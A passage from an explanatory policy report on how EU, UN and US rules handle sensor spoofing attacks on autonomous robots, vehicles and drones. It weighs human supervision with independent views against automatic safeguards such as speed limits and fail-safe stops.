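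It is unclear how the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's terms apply to sensor attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the Act's language with machine-learning research in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. A projected image that makes a model misclassify an object fits the Act's wording about inputs that cause mistakes. A counterfeit GPS position fits it less well, because the model may respond correctly to the position it received. The Act's broader duty to resist interference by outsiders seems to fit that case better.

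These duties do not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026. Under the amendment, they will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring. They will apply from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

### Machines, vehicles and drones

The amendment also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules, so Articles 14 and 15 will not apply directly to most warehouse robots. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. A memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website lists human oversight among the subjects these requirements must cover. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning because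 workers could die if an AI system that protects them fails. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the EU intends to reorganize the duties, not remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and its existing text is more specific about robots than the AI Act is. It defines a "supervisor" as a person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery (European Union, 2026). Remote supervisors may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and may do so only when they can see its movement and working area "directly or indirectly." The information the machine sends must give the supervisor a "complete and accurate view" of its operation and movement.

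This text comes close to requiring an independent view, but not clearly. "Indirectly" could mean through a ceiling camera or through the robot's own sensors. The machine has to provide the complete and accurate view, which it cannot do if its readings are false. A strict regulator could therefore conclude that the manufacturer must add a source that the false signal would not affect, but the text does not explicitly require one.

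Several other provisions bear on sensor attacks:

- Control systems must, where appropriate, withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazard. This is the nearest thing to a duty of sensor integrity. Its effect depends on which attacks count as foreseeable, and the lack of recorded laser or ultrasonic attacks on robots would help a manufacturer argue that they do not.
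- Depending on the risk, an autonomous machine must work in an enclosed area, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both. A fence still works when the LiDAR reading is false.
- Machines that can change their own behavior must allow the recording of data on safety-related decisions, and someone must keep those data for a year so that authorities can check compliance. The text does not specifically mention raw sensor readings, which the warehouse reviewer would need.
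- The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives it an order. An operator who could see that the aisle was empty should therefore not be able to drive the robot through an obstacle that it still detects. This protects a person the camera has missed, but it can also leave the robot stuck.

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must use a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One part of the package is a draft UN regulation that, under the procedure the United Nations (2026) describes, will count as adopted in early 2027 unless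 enough countries object. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the original rules do not address remote assistance, so they do not specify what a remote assistant must be able to see.

The United States is still working on Part 108, its rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) notes that the proposed rule would require operators to have training, safety and cybersecurity programs. One flight coordinator could oversee several drones at once, according to AirData, a drone software company. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* reports that a draft of the rule went to the White House for review in July 2026.

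The proposal relies partly on drones and other aircraft broadcasting their positions. An opinion article, Autonomy Global's *Why GPS-Only Solutions Are Not Enough*, argues that this makes GPS the proposal's greatest weakness and calls for independent surveillance, which would give supervisors a position that does not come from the drone's own receiver. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, requires officials to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write rules on AI safety components in civil aviation. Those requirements do not settle whether supervisors must have an independent view, so officials could take them into account without requiring one.

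The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. One of the four proposed safeguards is that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in." Burnham was mainly concerned with advanced models that might improve themselves, and the statement creates no legal duty. It does not mention sensors or independent views, but a supervisor who sees only a false reading cannot tell that a robot is going wrong.

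How regulators test compliance may matter a great deal. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the warehouse operator has a screen and a stop button. In an experiment, testers could feed the robot a false reading and measure how many operators notice and how long they take.

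### More supervision or more automation

More human supervision makes sense where people have information the robot lacks. An automatic safeguard that uses the robot's LiDAR will not stop for a person the LiDAR has missed, but a worker in the aisle might shout or press the emergency stop. Feng and colleagues warn that attacks on a robot's perception or localization may cause unsafe actions without triggering the higher-level checks on its decisions. People can also use evidence that no designer planned for, as the ships' crews near Long Beach did when they compared GPS problems by radio. Someone also has to decide when a stopped machine may restart, and a person can be held accountable for that decision.

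Close supervision removes much of the benefit of autonomy. A warehouse with one person beside every robot would save little labor. Extra remote operators are cheaper, but they help little if they all watch the same LiDAR data.

Automatic safeguards work better than human oversight when time is short or one person supervises many machines, because they can react in a fraction of a second and check every robot continuously. People are also poorly suited to constant monitoring, and the Machinery Regulation directs manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that there is no evidence that human oversight works as a safeguard. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an expert complains that too many people treat it as a panacea. The claim that there is no evidence is too strong for sensor attacks,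 since the Duke drone operators were usually right. However, those operators had a prompt and an independent view that many real supervisors lack.

Some automatic safeguards work whether or not the sensor readings are true. At half its speed, the warehouse robot would stop within 0.3 meters instead of 1.1. If its motor cannot exceed that lower speed, the limit holds whatever the sensors report. Feng and colleagues recommend combining such hardware safeguards with software that blocks unsafe commands while the robot is working. They suggest measuring how quickly the hardware responds and how often the robot recovers after researchers deliberately introduce faults.

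These safeguards also have drawbacks. A slower robot does less work, and a speed limit does not help a drone find its position. Alt and colleagues argue that methods for monitoring physical AI need to become much more efficient to keep up with a robot's fast control loops. They also argue that there are no good technical solutions yet for the oversight, robustness and cybersecurity that the AI Act requires. Shutting down a fleet may require people to visit many sites, they note, while a permanent network connection for remote control creates security risks.

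The evidence supports letting a machine stop automatically if it can do so safely, and having a person decide whether to restart it, because a late stop can injure someone and a needless one usually does little harm. After the stop, the person has time to consult an independent view and, if that is not good enough, to go and look. Machines that cannot simply stop, such as a drone over water or a car in fast traffic, need an automatic fallback that does not rely on the suspect sensor, because a supervisor may not find another source of information in time.

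The evidence for this division of work is indirect, because researchers have mostly tested people and automatic defenses separately. A direct test would expose a warehouse robot to the same false readings with a human supervisor, with automatic safeguards, and with both, then compare collisions and hours of lost work.
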